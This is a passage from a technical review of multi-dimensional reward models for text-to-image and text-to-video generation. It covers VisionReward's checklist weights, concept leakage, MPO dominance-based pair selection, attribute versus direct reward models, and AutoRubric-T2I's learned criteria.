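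Many of the low accuracies are on questions about the top of a scale. The judge scored 52.1% on "very clear", 46.5% on "exceptionally beautiful" colors and 43.1% on "very stable" image quality. A likely cause is the balanced training data, which may have taught the judge to answer "yes" too often for options that annotators seldom chose. If so, a "yes" to "very stable" means something closer to "fairly stable". That answer can still help predict preferences, which would explain why a question the judge usually gets wrong has a weight of 0.269.

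Questions with accuracy below 55% have a combined weight of 0.651, about a sixth of the video weight outside alignment. A user who takes those answers literally will often be wrong about the clip, even when the total score ranks it correctly.

Xu and colleagues also ran an easier test in which they merged neighboring steps of each scale to make the distinctions plainer. VisionReward was right 79% to 84% of the time on four image dimensions and 65% to 75% of the time on four video dimensions, beating GPT-4o and Gemini on all eight. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on preservation, which includes whether objects keep their shape, from 47.8% for the original CogVLM2 to 72.0%. Accuracy on physics reached only 68.1%.

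Xu and colleagues found that the judge's answers along the same scale were consistent more than 97% of the time in seven dimensions, but only 88.2% of the time in physics. Consistency is a weaker test than accuracy because consistent answers can still be wrong.

The claim that the weights show why people prefer a clip has the least support. When answers to different questions are correlated, weight can shift from one question to another, and because weights can't be negative, they can't show some possible dislikes. The weights also depend on which clips people compared. If all three generators kept objects intact, for instance, shape would rarely decide a comparison, however much people care about it. A better way to test the reasons would be to change only one property of a clip, such as its sharpness, and ask people to choose between the two versions.

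### When an answer carries more than its question

Concept bottleneck models predict named attributes and compute their output from those predictions. An attribute's score can mislead when it contains information beyond the attribute itself, a problem called leakage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes a model that must tell odd handwritten digits from even ones using the scores for only two of the ten digits. It would have to guess on the other eight if the scores were yes-or-no answers, but with decimal scores it does much better than chance, because small variations in the two scores carry some information about what the digit looks like.

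The output can then be right for reasons that have little to do with the named attributes. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that a leaky score can no longer be read as the probability that the attribute is present. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) distinguishes extra information about the final task from extra information about the other attributes, and identifies the first as the more common kind and the main threat to interpretability.

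VisionReward is well protected against the usual form of this problem. Its judge is trained on the annotators' checklist answers, without data on which clip people preferred, and passes on a "yes" or "no" rather than a probability. Kao and colleagues' system is more exposed because it passes on the probability of "yes", and VisionReward's image version is too if it uses VQAScore's probability directly.

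Whether yes-or-no answers can leak depends on the definition of leakage. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines it as the information about the output that decimal scores contain and the corresponding yes-or-no answers don't. Under that definition, rounding the scores to yes or no removes all leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* also treats models with yes-or-no attributes as free of leakage.

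*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) instead compares the predicted attribute with the true one. Leakage about the task occurs when

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y).

Here Cᵢ is the true value of attribute i, Ĉᵢ is the model's prediction of it, and Y is the output to be predicted. I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reveals about another. By this definition, a yes-or-no answer can leak if its mistakes help predict Y. Suppose the judge tends to call attractive clips "very stable" whether or not they are. Its answers would match the annotators' less often, but they could predict preferences better than correct answers would.

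The 43.1% accuracy and 0.269 weight for "very stable" fit that description, but they also fit the simpler explanation that the judge answers "yes" too readily. The published numbers aren't enough to determine which is right.

Either way, correcting an answer by hand becomes risky. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) lists the loss of useful corrections among the problems leakage causes. VisionReward's regression fitted the 0.269 weight to the judge's use of "very stable". If a person changes the judge's answer to what an annotator would have said, the weight no longer matches the answer it multiplies, and the corrected score could predict preferences worse than the original.

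Leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't lower a model's accuracy. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example in which a model predicts whether a person is male by storing the name of a basketball team in the attribute "young". The paper's test starts with the attributes least related to the output and gradually adds the rest. If the learned values predict the output better than the true values at any stage, that is a sign of leakage.

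A version of this test looks possible for VisionReward's images. The annotated set includes 8,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic, which also records which image people preferred. Using the pairs that the judge didn't train on, researchers could fit one regression that predicts these preferences from the annotators' answers and another that predicts them from the judge's. If the judge's answers predicted better, they would have to contain information about preference that the annotators' answers lack.

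Removing leakage might make the reward model less accurate, though. A list of attributes always leaves something out, and leaked information can fill part of the gap. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* notes that some models can bypass their attributes, and that forcing them to rely on the attributes alone can make their predictions substantially worse. If VisionReward's wrong answers also carry useful information, a judge that matched the annotators more closely could make the reward model agree less often with people's choices, at least until new questions captured that information.

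## Using VisionReward's separate scores to steer training

A scalar preference model gives a developer one number to maximize. VisionReward's nine subtotals also let the developer rule out certain trade-offs, for example by not counting a sharper clip as better if it follows the prompt less well.

Xu and colleagues trained SDXL with DPO on human choices from Pick-a-Pic and used VisionReward to score its images for 10,000 prompts before and after training. The images became more attractive but somewhat less safe, and they had more faults in human bodies. Xu and colleagues explain that every human choice mixes several qualities. If people pick a beautiful picture with a bad hand over a dull one with a good hand, the generator learns from the bad hand too.

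### Two rules for choosing pairs

DPO needs a winner and a loser for each prompt. The simplest rule makes the clip with the higher total the winner, usually with a minimum lead. Xu and colleagues' alternative, Multi-Objective Preference Optimization (MPO), adds a condition. Clip i can beat clip j only if

Rₖ(i) ≥ Rₖ(j) for every dimension k,

where Rₖ is the subtotal for dimension k. Clip i then "dominates" clip j. The training step is still DPO, and only the choice of pairs changes.

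Suppose a generator makes three clips of a dog on a beach, and the judge's answers differ on only four of the weighted questions:

| Question | Dimension | Weight | Clip A | Clip B | Clip C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it meet most of the requirements? | Alignment | 0.252 | no | yes | no |
| Is the movement completely realistic? | Fidelity | 0.439 | yes | no | no |
| Are the details very refined? | Fidelity | 0.429 | yes | no | yes |
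| Is the image quality very stable? | Stability | 0.269 | yes | no | no |
| **Points from these answers** | | | **1.137** | **0.252** | **0.429** |

When Xu and colleagues compared the two rules, they required a lead of 0.8 for ordinary DPO and 0.6 for MPO. Clip A leads clip B by 0.885, so ordinary DPO accepts the pair, but MPO rejects it because clip B follows the prompt better. Clip A leads clip C by only 0.708, too little for ordinary DPO, but MPO accepts that pair because clip A is at least as good on every dimension.

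Under MPO, a strength can still offset a weakness within the same dimension. A clip with realistic movement and rough details gets 0.439 from the two fidelity questions, and a clip with the opposite answers gets 0.429, so the first counts as better on fidelity.

The rule also has to allow ties. All four safety questions have zero weight, so every clip has a safety subtotal of 0, and a rule requiring improvement on every dimension would reject every pair. *VIBE* (2026), which describes an image editor, does require improvement on every score, but it uses only two, one for following the instruction and one for aesthetic quality.

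### Training CogVideoX

In the main video experiment, Xu and colleagues trained CogVideoX-2B, the smaller version of a model that had generated some of VisionReward's training clips. They took about 22,000 prompts from VidProM, generated four videos for each, and kept about 9,400 pairs of videos that met MPO's criteria.

The four videos for each prompt can form six pairs, or roughly 132,000 pairs in total, and the rule kept about 7% of them. The generator therefore had to make more than nine clips for every pair kept. In the image experiment, which used eight SDXL images for each of 63,165 prompts, about 43% of the possible pairs passed. This is probably partly because the image version has only five dimensions on which a winner can fall short.

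Xu and colleagues trained the generator for about 500 steps, saved a copy every 40 steps, and kept the one that VisionReward scored highest on held-out data. They then compared it with the original generator and with one trained by DPO using VideoScore as the reward. Five annotators judged pairs of samples and preferred the VisionReward-trained generator to both.

The automatic results are more mixed. VBench measures the first four rows below, and VisionReward itself scores the last four, on MonetBench prompts:

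| Measure | Original | Trained with VideoScore | Trained with VisionReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human action | 98.20 | 97.60 | **98.40** |
| Scene | 55.60 | 56.25 | **57.57** |
| Multiple objects | 68.43 | 68.66 | **71.54** |
| Appearance style | **24.20** | 23.96 | 24.02 |
| Stability | 0.272 | 0.242 | **0.309** |
| Dynamic | **0.047** | 0.046 | 0.036 |
| Physics | 0.323 | 0.319 | **0.337** |
| Preservation | 0.584 | 0.557 | **0.661** |

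The clearest gain on a measure independent of VisionReward is 3.1 points on showing several objects together. Training with VideoScore improved two of the four VBench measures and worsened the other two, so the paper's statement that this training tends to make the generator worse depends largely on VisionReward's own scores. The comparison with VideoScore probably changes both the reward model and the selection rule, so it is hard to tell how much MPO itself contributed.

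The dynamic score fell by almost a quarter after training with VisionReward but barely changed after training with VideoScore. None of the four VBench measures in the table would detect a loss of movement.

For images, Xu and colleagues compared a generator trained on about 760,000 MPO pairs, chosen using VisionReward, with generators trained on similar numbers of pairs chosen by HPSv2 or by people. The VisionReward-trained and HPSv2-trained generators had similar PickScore results, at 22.61 and 22.58. On HPSv2's own measure, the HPSv2-trained generator scored slightly higher, at 0.292 against 0.289. Human annotators preferred the VisionReward-trained generator here too.

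### The rules compared directly

A second video experiment isolates the selection rule better. Xu and colleagues trained the larger CogVideoX-5B on about 5,000 pairs for each rule, with VisionReward scoring the clips in both cases and the same training settings. VisionReward then scored the resulting generators on MonetBench:

| Generator | Alignment | Quality | Dynamic | Physics | Preservation | Total |
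|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.733 | 0.660 | **0.053** | 0.344 | 0.653 | 4.303 |
| Ordinary DPO | 1.697 | 0.680 | 0.034 | **0.356** | **0.741** | 4.515 |
| DPO with MPO pairs | **1.766** | **0.688** | 0.042 | **0.356** | 0.721 | **4.573** |

Ordinary DPO made the generator follow prompts slightly less well, and MPO reversed that loss. MPO scored 0.069 higher than ordinary DPO on alignment but only 0.058 higher in total, because ordinary DPO did better on preservation. MPO's advantage in this experiment therefore came mostly from protecting alignment.

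The two training sets shared most of their pairs. Of the 5,270 pairs that ordinary DPO used, 3,814 satisfied the dominance condition, and the other 1,456 (28%) contained a trade-off that MPO's rule excludes. Replacing those 1,456 with dominant pairs that had smaller leads increased the gain in total score from 0.212 to 0.270. Xu and colleagues report no error bars for these scores, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference would recur in another training run.

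The effect was smaller with MaPO, a training method that uses pairs but doesn't need a frozen copy of the generator. The original generator's total score was 4.303. MaPO alone lowered it to 4.295, and MaPO with MPO pairs raised it to 4.321. The dynamic score rose from 0.053 to 0.055 in that run, so MPO doesn't always reduce it, but the generator changed very little.

### Why the improvement is less balanced than it looks

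Xu and colleagues present MPO as a way to improve some qualities without weakening others. Their evidence for the 5B generator comes from VisionReward, which they also used to choose the training pairs. This training should raise the generator's VisionReward scores, and those scores can't show any damage that VisionReward doesn't detect.

Even by VisionReward's own measure, the dynamic score fell from 0.053 to 0.042, even though no winner in the MPO pairs had a lower dynamic subtotal than the loser. This may have happened because, under the published weights, the dynamic subtotal counts only camera motion, so a pair can pass the dominance test even if objects move less in the winner. Xu and colleagues don't make this inference.

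In the beach example, suppose the dog stands still in clip A and runs in clip C, and the camera is fixed in both. Clip A still dominates clip C. A generator trained on many such pairs could learn to favor calm scenes. It might then reduce camera movement as well, because it may have learned to associate camera movement with movement in the scene.

The physics score, which measures only whether the content belongs to the physical world, gives little protection either. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, the rise from 0.344 to 0.356 means the share of clips with a "yes" rose from about 87% to 90%. MonetBench includes prompts for surreal scenes and animated styles, so some of that rise could come from making fantasy look ordinary.

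Wu, Kag and colleagues (2025) give a general reason in *DenseDPO* to expect still clips to win comparisons. Current generators are good at slow, clean clips but tend to produce visible faults when things move a lot. Two clips made from independent random noise often differ in both movement and faults, and people usually choose the one without faults. The paper cites VisionReward's results with CogVideoX as an example of the resulting loss of movement.

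Wu and colleagues instead remove the difference in movement before anyone compares the clips. They add noise to a real video, then have the generator clean it up twice, starting from different noise. Both results keep roughly the original motion and differ mainly in local detail. Unlike dominance, this works even if no question measures motion. But the generator learns less about visual quality and following the prompt from such similar pairs. Wu and colleagues recover most of this loss by comparing short segments instead of whole clips. In over 60% of their pairs, each clip was preferred in at least one segment.

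A later result supports the suspicion that VisionReward is barely sensitive to movement. *GraftOOD* (2026) compares two ways of training a video generator. The resulting generators scored 4.86 and 44.41 on VBench's Dynamic Degree, roughly the percentage of clips with clear movement, yet VisionReward gave them similar scores. The totals could also be similar because gains and losses cancelled out, and *GraftOOD* warns that more movement isn't necessarily better movement.

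Other video rewards share this tendency with VisionReward. The survey by Li and colleagues finds that they generally favor sharp, stable output and so encourage nearly static clips. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching* (2026), training on VideoAlign, which scores motion quality separately, lowered the generator's Dynamic Degree from 54.17 to 2.78. People can rate the motion in a nearly still clip as good because it has no visible flaws.

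### Changing the weights by hand

A developer who notices the missing motion could, in principle, correct it directly. Changing a question's weight from w to w′ adds w′ − w to the score of every clip that gets a "yes" and doesn't change the other scores. If the developer gives "Is the object's motion not static?" a weight of 0.3, clip C gains 0.3 for its running dog, and clip A's lead shrinks from 0.708 to 0.408.

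The size of the new weight is crucial when pairs are chosen by total score. Under MPO, however, even a weight of 0.001 would stop clip A from dominating clip C by giving clip C the higher dynamic subtotal. Doubling all the alignment weights wouldn't change which clips dominate which, but it would help some pairs reach the minimum lead. A developer using MPO therefore controls training mainly by choosing which questions count and how to group them.

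The correction would also cause problems. The judge matches the annotators on that motion question only 66.5% of the time, so MPO would throw out many good pairs. The question also ignores the prompt, so clips that are meant to be still would not earn its points. And after a developer edits a weight, the Bradley-Terry formula no longer gives the probability that people prefer one clip to another, because the score now includes the developer's priorities.

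Dropping a question sets its weight to zero, but the other weights were fitted with that question included. For example, the weight for very refined details may include some credit for clarity, so dropping that question would remove credit for both from the score unless the developer refitted the other weights.

Xu and colleagues tested removing questions with small weights, but only for predicting preferences. On HPDv2 images, predictions using the 16 questions with the largest weights were 81.4% accurate, compared with 81.7% for the full list and 71.1% for the top two. A question that rarely changes a prediction could still matter in training if it detects a fault that the generator would otherwise learn to exploit.

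A floor differs from both because a high subtotal can't make up for a low one. In a plain sum, good alignment can offset bad fidelity, but with a fidelity floor the developer rejects any clip whose fidelity subtotal is below, say, 0.5, whatever its total. MPO sets a kind of moving floor, since the winner's subtotals must at least match the loser's. But if both clips are bad, the less bad one can still become a training example. A fixed floor would exclude it, but only if the subtotal measures what the developer cares about, and a floor on VisionReward's physics score would mostly exclude fantasy clips.

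Xu and colleagues did not test hand-edited weights or fixed floors in training. The closest evidence comes from systems that combine a few separate reward models, which allows a coarser version of the same control. The velocity-matching experiments added a reward for movement, calculated from how far pixels shift between frames, to VideoAlign and the image preference model HPSv3. With the movement reward, Dynamic Degree rose to 75.00 and the overall VBench score rose from 80.39 to 84.13. VBench also calculates Dynamic Degree from pixel movement, so the movement reward was almost certain to raise it.

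Adding a movement term doesn't always work well. *GraftOOD* combined a similar movement reward with HPSv3 and found that it slowed the loss of movement without preventing it. *LongCat-Video Technical Report* (2025) had more success with a learned motion reward, which offset HPSv3's tendency to produce static videos. The motion reward model takes grayscale clips as input so that it can't reward particular colors. *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) also discourages static videos by giving the amount of movement its own reward, one of six.

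Choosing the weights remains mostly trial and error. *A Systematic Post-Train Framework for Video Generation* (2026) tuned the balance among four rewards during development and calls it crucial, because too much emphasis on the prompt can make videos look less natural. *Inference-Time Text-to-Video Alignment with Diffusion Latent Beam Search* (2025) searched more methodically, trying weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 for each of six measures of video quality and ranking the combinations by how well they agreed with scores from VLMs. Those weights were meant to guide generation without retraining the generator, and they were chosen to match VLM scores, so the search doesn't show whether a person can state a priority and get videos that reflect it.

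The right weights may also change during training. *Rethinking Reward Signals in Video GRPO* (2025) argues that fixed weights keep training the generator on qualities it has already learned, where the remaining score differences are mostly noise. Its method lowers the weight of those rewards as training goes on. Good scores on separate dimensions also don't guarantee a good video. Liu and colleagues, whose VideoReward scores visual quality, motion quality and prompt alignment separately, found that too much DPO training made the videos markedly worse even while alignment improved on specific dimensions.

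## A 2024 experiment in which detailed feedback lowered accuracy

Separate scores give a developer more control over training, but their total may predict people's judgments less accurately than a single learned score. Collins and colleagues tested this for generated images in 2024, in an early direct comparison of the two approaches. The images came from DALL-E and Stable Diffusion, and most of the attribute labels came from PaLI, a 2022 VLM. These models are now old, so the size of the effects may not carry over to current systems, but the second of the two experiments shows a problem that a better VLM wouldn't solve by itself.

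### The two reward models

The data consisted of about 5,000 images made for more than 1,300 prompts. Nine people rated each image from 1 to 4 for how well it would suit a particular use: a phone background, a T-shirt or a presentation slide. Collins and colleagues averaged the ratings and used a cutoff to label each image good or bad.

Both reward models used the same fixed embeddings, which are lists of numbers that existing networks compute from the image and the prompt. The direct model was a small neural network that predicted the good-or-bad label from the embeddings. The attribute model was a concept bottleneck model, in which a network of the same design predicted up to 12 attributes and a logistic regression combined those predictions.

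Eight attributes described the image itself, such as whether it was bright, distorted or photorealistic, and PaLI labeled them. The other four covered whether the image matched the objects, adjectives, actions and relations in the prompt. Their labels came from VQ², which turns a prompt into questions and has a VLM check them against the image.

PaLI and VQ² only supplied training labels. To score a new image, the attribute model had to predict every attribute from the embeddings, whereas VisionReward's judge takes the clip itself as input. The attribute model therefore had no information about a new image that the direct model lacked. The attribute labels could help only by making the network learn better from the same examples, and Collins and colleagues expected this benefit to be largest when there were few examples.

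### Experiment 1: human ratings

The direct model predicted the ratings of held-out images better, as measured by ROC-AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen good image above a randomly chosen bad one. Using both kinds of attribute worked better than using image quality alone, but still worse than the direct model. Most of the learned weight went to matching the prompt.

Collins and colleagues then had both models score newly generated images and selected 194 pairs on which the models clearly disagreed. Three people judged each pair. They preferred the direct model's choice 25.6% of the time, preferred the attribute model's choice 24.9% of the time, and were unsure 49.5% of the time. The direct model's advantage had disappeared, with about 149 votes to the attribute model's 145.

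One possible reason is that the new images came from a different generator, so the direct model's better fit to the original images may not have helped much. The test also had fewer than 300 definite votes, so even a true preference of 55% to 45% could plausibly have produced a near tie.

### What each label costs

The attribute model also needed more labels, because each image required up to 12 attribute labels as well as the overall rating. Collins and colleagues assumed that every label cost the same, and on that assumption the direct model gave better predictions for any given budget.

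The human comparisons showed that the real costs vary a lot. In separate tasks, people chose the image they preferred overall or the one that was more distorted, brighter and so on. The last column below divides the average time by the share of answers that were not "unsure":

| Judgment | Average seconds | Unsure | Seconds per definite answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | 52.7 | 49.5% | 104 |
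| Distorted | 56.1 | 31.3% | 82 |
| Bright | 18.4 | 43.6% | 33 |
| Captivating | 20.2 | 62.5% | 54 |
| Photorealistic | 19.4 | 37.5% | 31 |
| Chaotic | 24.1 | 73.9% | 92 |
| Visually compelling | 16.2 | 63.6% | 45 |
| Disturbing | 19.2 | 83.2% | 114 |
| Funny | 12.8 | 98.6% | 914 |

The eight attribute judgments together took 186 seconds, about 3.5 times as long as one overall judgment. Six of the eight took less time per definite answer than the overall judgment did. "Funny" was the quickest question to answer but took by far the most time per definite answer, because people could almost never tell which image was funnier.

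These times are for comparing two images, so labeling single images could take longer or shorter. They still suggest that a short list of well-chosen questions could be practical. The three attributes that matter in the second experiment (photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic) took 60 seconds in total.

### Experiment 2: a target with known attributes

Collins and colleagues didn't know which attributes people had considered when they rated the images. For the second experiment, they replaced the human ratings with an artificial target. A decision tree labeled each image good or bad based on PaLI's answers about whether it was photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic, without using the prompt.

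With those three attributes, the attribute model beat the direct model, and adding the other image attributes made little difference. When the attribute model had only the other attributes, its accuracy fell sharply. It put more weight on related attributes, such as "captivating" in place of "visually compelling", but this didn't make up for the missing three.

### Which explanations the second experiment supports

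Collins and colleagues suggest that the attribute model may have done poorly in Experiment 1 because the attributes were the wrong ones, the simulated labels differed from human judgments, a weighted sum was too simple, or the embeddings were too weak.

Experiment 2 most strongly supports the explanation that the attributes were wrong, because changing only the list of attributes turned a clear success into a failure. That doesn't prove the same thing happened with the human ratings, but a list of 12 attributes that includes "funny" and "disturbing" probably left out much of what people liked.

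The experiment can't show whether the simulated labels were too noisy, because PaLI's answers defined the target and so were correct by definition. Go and colleagues' results for text suggest that answer quality matters. When their compositional model used GPT-3.5 instead of the weaker Flan-T5-XL to score its features, its win rate rose from 74% to 81% on one dataset and from 58% to 67% on the other.

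A weighted sum was good enough in Experiment 2, but the target may have been easy for a weighted sum to match. Suppose the tree calls an image good only if it is photorealistic, visually compelling and not chaotic. Adding 1 for each of the two desirable attributes and subtracting 1 for chaos gives every good image a score of 2 and every other image at most 1, so a sum can reproduce the tree exactly. Human taste may not be so simple. For example, people may want photorealism on a slide but not on a T-shirt.

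Some evidence supports weak embeddings as an explanation. Even with the right three attributes, the model fell short of a perfect score, and Collins and colleagues suspect that the embeddings lost some necessary detail. Since both models used the same embeddings, this loss explains the direct model's lead only if the embeddings captured overall appeal better than individual attributes. That is plausible, because the image embeddings came from a network built to predict aesthetic quality.

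### How a missing question distorts the others

A missing question can also give the remaining questions misleading weights. In the earlier example of a dog catching a ball, the reward model had three questions and agreed with 190 of 300 human choices. Suppose the designers forget to ask whether the dog catches the ball:

- In the first 100 pairs, the clips differ only in the catch. The model now gives both clips the same score and has to guess, so it gets about 50 right.
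- In the next 100, people chose a distorted dog that catches the ball over an intact dog that doesn't 60 times. The model can see only the difference in shape, so the regression gives an intact dog a weight of ln(40/60), or −0.41.
- In the last 100, only sharpness differs, and the model still gets 55 right.

Total agreement falls to 165 out of 300, or 55%. A generator trained on this reward would also learn to distort dogs. VisionReward's ban on negative weights would prevent that by setting the weight to zero, but agreement would fall further, to about 52%. A strange weight can therefore mean that a question is missing.

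Leakage can partly hide the problem. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* found that models with incomplete lists were as accurate as models with complete ones when training put little emphasis on predicting the attributes correctly. The models with incomplete lists became less accurate when training emphasized this more.

Some newer designs deliberately pass extra information from the image to the final step. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) tested three of them on pictures of robots, with foot shape missing from the list of attributes. Even with every listed attribute corrected, none beat an ordinary end-to-end network. In one design, a separate classifier could recover the foot shape from the model's internal values with up to 99% accuracy, but the final step made little use of it.

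Xu and colleagues ran an easy test when they dropped VisionReward's small-weight questions, and removing important questions would be a harder one. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) sets up such a test for image classifiers by cutting a list of bird attributes from 112 to 22.

### Later comparisons in text

In the closest later comparison, *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter language model to predict human ratings of text responses. One version learned to predict five attributes (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity) and combined them with weights. The other learned to predict only helpfulness.

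The five-attribute version scored 92.4% on RewardBench, a set of about 3,000 comparisons, and the helpfulness version scored 93.0%. This experiment used neither simulated labels nor fixed embeddings, and detailed feedback still didn't improve the overall score, although the 0.6-point difference was small enough to be chance. The five-attribute version did slightly better on the benchmark's hardest chat comparisons, scoring 85.5% against 84.2%.

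The missing-attribute problem was probably mild here, because helpfulness is close to an overall verdict. The difference between two responses' helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.90 with how strongly people preferred one to the other. A list that includes such a broad attribute can't leave out much, but it also explains less. Go and colleagues' 13 features include helpfulness too, which may be one reason their result was more favorable than that of Collins and colleagues.

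Wang and colleagues also trained models on another kind of detail, people's written reasons for their choices. These models scored 88.1%, compared with 90.0% for similar models trained only on which response won. The dataset had fewer than 7,000 comparisons, and the reasons were free-form, so more structured explanations might work better.

Splitting a judgment into parts has mixed results even without training. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) compared essay grading with one overall rubric against grading with separate criteria. Separate criteria didn't consistently improve agreement with people, and the result depended on how complex the overall rubric was and how the separate grades were combined. Requiring one essay to be at least as good as the other on every criterion was very sensitive to a single disagreement. Xu and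 colleagues' rule for choosing training pairs could have the same weakness.

In 2025, Laguna and colleagues built a concept bottleneck reward model for text with 10 attributes, but their experiment doesn't test for missing attributes. They calculated the preference labels as a weighted sum of the same 10 attributes, so the list was complete and a weighted sum was the right way to combine them.

To reduce labeling, the system repeatedly requests the labels expected to lower its uncertainty most, instead of requiring a label for every attribute of every pair. Its attribute predictions improved faster than with randomly chosen labels, which made the model easier to trust as an explanation, but its accuracy on preferences stayed about the same.

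Attributes may help more if the model also has access to the full input. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, added four measured features to ordinary text reward models: length, toxicity, signs of refusal, and similarity between the prompt and the response. Ten models had ROC-AUC scores below 0.74 without the features, and the best score with them was 0.84. The network still received the full text, so it could use information that the features missed. However, its score, unlike a checklist score, doesn't follow from a list of answers.

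### When leaving something out helps

All these comparisons treat human judgments as the target, but sometimes a developer doesn't want the reward model to learn everything in those judgments. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's published principles for its model Claude to build a rubric of 329 criteria for text. They fitted weights to the 89 criteria most useful in their experiments.

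In one test, a language model recommended one of two jobs to a person, and the researchers altered the preference labels to favor gender stereotypes. Ordinary reward models passed much of this bias on to the language models trained with them. With the rubric, stereotyped recommendations barely increased. The rubric had a criterion for whether a response treated men and women differently, but not for which group benefited, so the regression could learn little of the stereotype.

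A narrower model can thus be better for training even though it predicts biased labels less accurately. But Gaebler and colleagues also warn that developers can't directly control any behavior the rubric omits, and that training may push a model toward such behavior.

Researchers have started to automate the search for missing attributes. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) automatically found features that matched the same number of hand-written ones from Go and colleagues, and did better with a larger set. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) turn what a trained scalar model has learned into a readable rubric. For generated images, Kao and colleagues learn the questions from human preferences.

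## AutoRubric-T2I: learning the questions from preference data

VisionReward uses hand-written questions and learns only their weights. AutoRubric-T2I, released in May 2026 by Kao and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, learns both the questions and the weights from human comparisons of images. A VLM explains why people preferred one image to another, turns the explanations into candidate criteria, and writes more criteria when the current ones favor the image people rejected. If the list lacks an important attribute, as it probably did in Collins and colleagues' experiment, the system has a way to find it.

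### From reasons to criteria

Kao and colleagues ran the method separately on two collections of human preferences, Pick-a-Pic and HPDv3. The scalar preference model HPSv3 was also trained on HPDv3. From each collection they selected 256 pairs of images, using an existing reward model to find pairs with a clear winner and grouping similar prompts so that the selection covered varied subjects.

Google's Gemini-3-Flash received each pair of images with its prompt and the human choice. It described both images, compared their visual quality and their match to the prompt, and explained why a person would prefer the winner. Given further instructions, it extracted general rules from the explanations and merged those with nearly the same meaning.

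The judge in the main experiments is Qwen3-VL-8B, a smaller open VLM. It receives one image, the prompt and one criterion at a time, and the system records the probability it assigns to "yes". Its instructions are to answer "yes" if a criterion mentions something the prompt didn't ask for. A criterion about legible lettering should therefore give two pictures of an empty beach about the same score and barely affect which one wins. VisionReward's masks serve a similar purpose, but here the judge has to recognize each time that the criterion doesn't apply.

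### How the penalty removes criteria

Logistic regression then fits the weights by minimizing

λ(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) − Σᵢ log σ(zᵢ(w₁dᵢ₁ + … + wₙdᵢₙ)).

dᵢⱼ is the probability of "yes" on criterion j for the first image in pair i, minus the probability for the second image. The label zᵢ is 1 if people chose the first image and −1 if they chose the second. The negated sum over pairs is the ordinary prediction loss, which gets smaller as the weights predict the choices better. The paper leaves out the minus sign, apparently by mistake. The term multiplied by λ is the L1 penalty, which grows with the total size of the weights.

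The L1 penalty increases at the same rate however small a weight is. Kao and colleagues' settings correspond to λ = 1, so raising a weight from 0 to 0.01 adds 0.01 to the penalty. This lowers the total loss only if it reduces the prediction loss by more than 0.01.

Suppose the "yes" probabilities for one criterion favor the chosen images by a total of 1.6 over the 256 pairs, and no other criterion has any weight yet. A weight of 0.01 would reduce the loss by about 0.008 but add a penalty of 0.01, so the best weight is exactly zero. If the total were 30, the same weight would reduce the loss by about 0.15, and the weight would grow until another 0.01 reduced the loss by only 0.01.

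A penalty on the squares of the weights wouldn't produce these zeros. A weight of 0.01 would add only 0.0001 to the penalty, so nearly every criterion would keep a small weight.

Redundant criteria drop out for the same reason. Once "the image is sharp" has a weight, giving one to "the image is not blurry" can't improve the predictions much, and the improvement may be smaller than the added penalty.

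The penalty is fairly weak at this setting. The first criterion to get a weight needs a total lead of only 2 over the 256 pairs, an average of less than one percentage point per pair. Kao and colleagues therefore also keep only the 20 criteria with the largest positive weights. They discard negative weights after the fit, whereas VisionReward prevents them during fitting.

### Writing new criteria from mistakes

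The system next checks which of the 256 pairs the remaining criteria rank wrongly and picks 16 of them, including both near misses and large errors. Later rounds add pairs in which both images score highly but in the wrong order, because these require finer distinctions.

For each of the 16 pairs, Gemini-3-Flash receives both images, the human choice and the current criteria. It explains what is missing from the criteria and writes new ones. The system then repeats the regression with the old and new criteria together. It stops using a pair that has been selected repeatedly, because the human choice may be too careless or unusual for any sensible criterion to explain. After 10 rounds, it returns the list of criteria that was most accurate on a separate validation set.

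The whole process takes two to four hours on four A6000 graphics processors and requires no neural network training. It uses 256 preference pairs, which is between 0.03% and 0.19% of the 137,000 to 798,000 pairs that Kao and colleagues list for older scalar models such as HPSv2 and PickScore. These figures don't quite support their claim that the method uses less than 0.01% of the preference data that standard reward models need. The count of 256 also leaves out the validation pairs and any comparisons used to train the reward model that helped select the 256, though the method still uses very little human labeling.

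### How often the criteria agree with people

The main test is MMRB2, which Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Multimodal RewardBench 2*. Its text-to-image part has 1,000 pairs from recent generators such as GPT-image-1 and Imagen 4. Hu and colleagues removed easy pairs, on which nine VLM judges almost always agreed. Human annotators agreed with each other about 95% of the time on the remaining pairs.

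Kao and colleagues also used the official test sets of HPDv3 and Pick-a-Pic. The table gives preference accuracy in percent:

| Reward model | MMRB2 | HPDv3 | Pick-a-Pic |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | 59.4 | 74.0 | 67.3 |
| UnifiedReward | 59.8 | 65.8 | 68.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B comparing the two images directly | 59.4 | 60.4 | 62.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with criteria from HPDv3 | 62.5 | 63.9 | 61.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with criteria from Pick-a-Pic | 62.4 | 61.5 | 63.2 |
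| Gemini-3-Flash comparing the two images directly | 70.8 | 65.6 | 70.3 |
| Gemini-3-Flash with criteria from HPDv3 | 70.8 | 70.0 | 69.0 |
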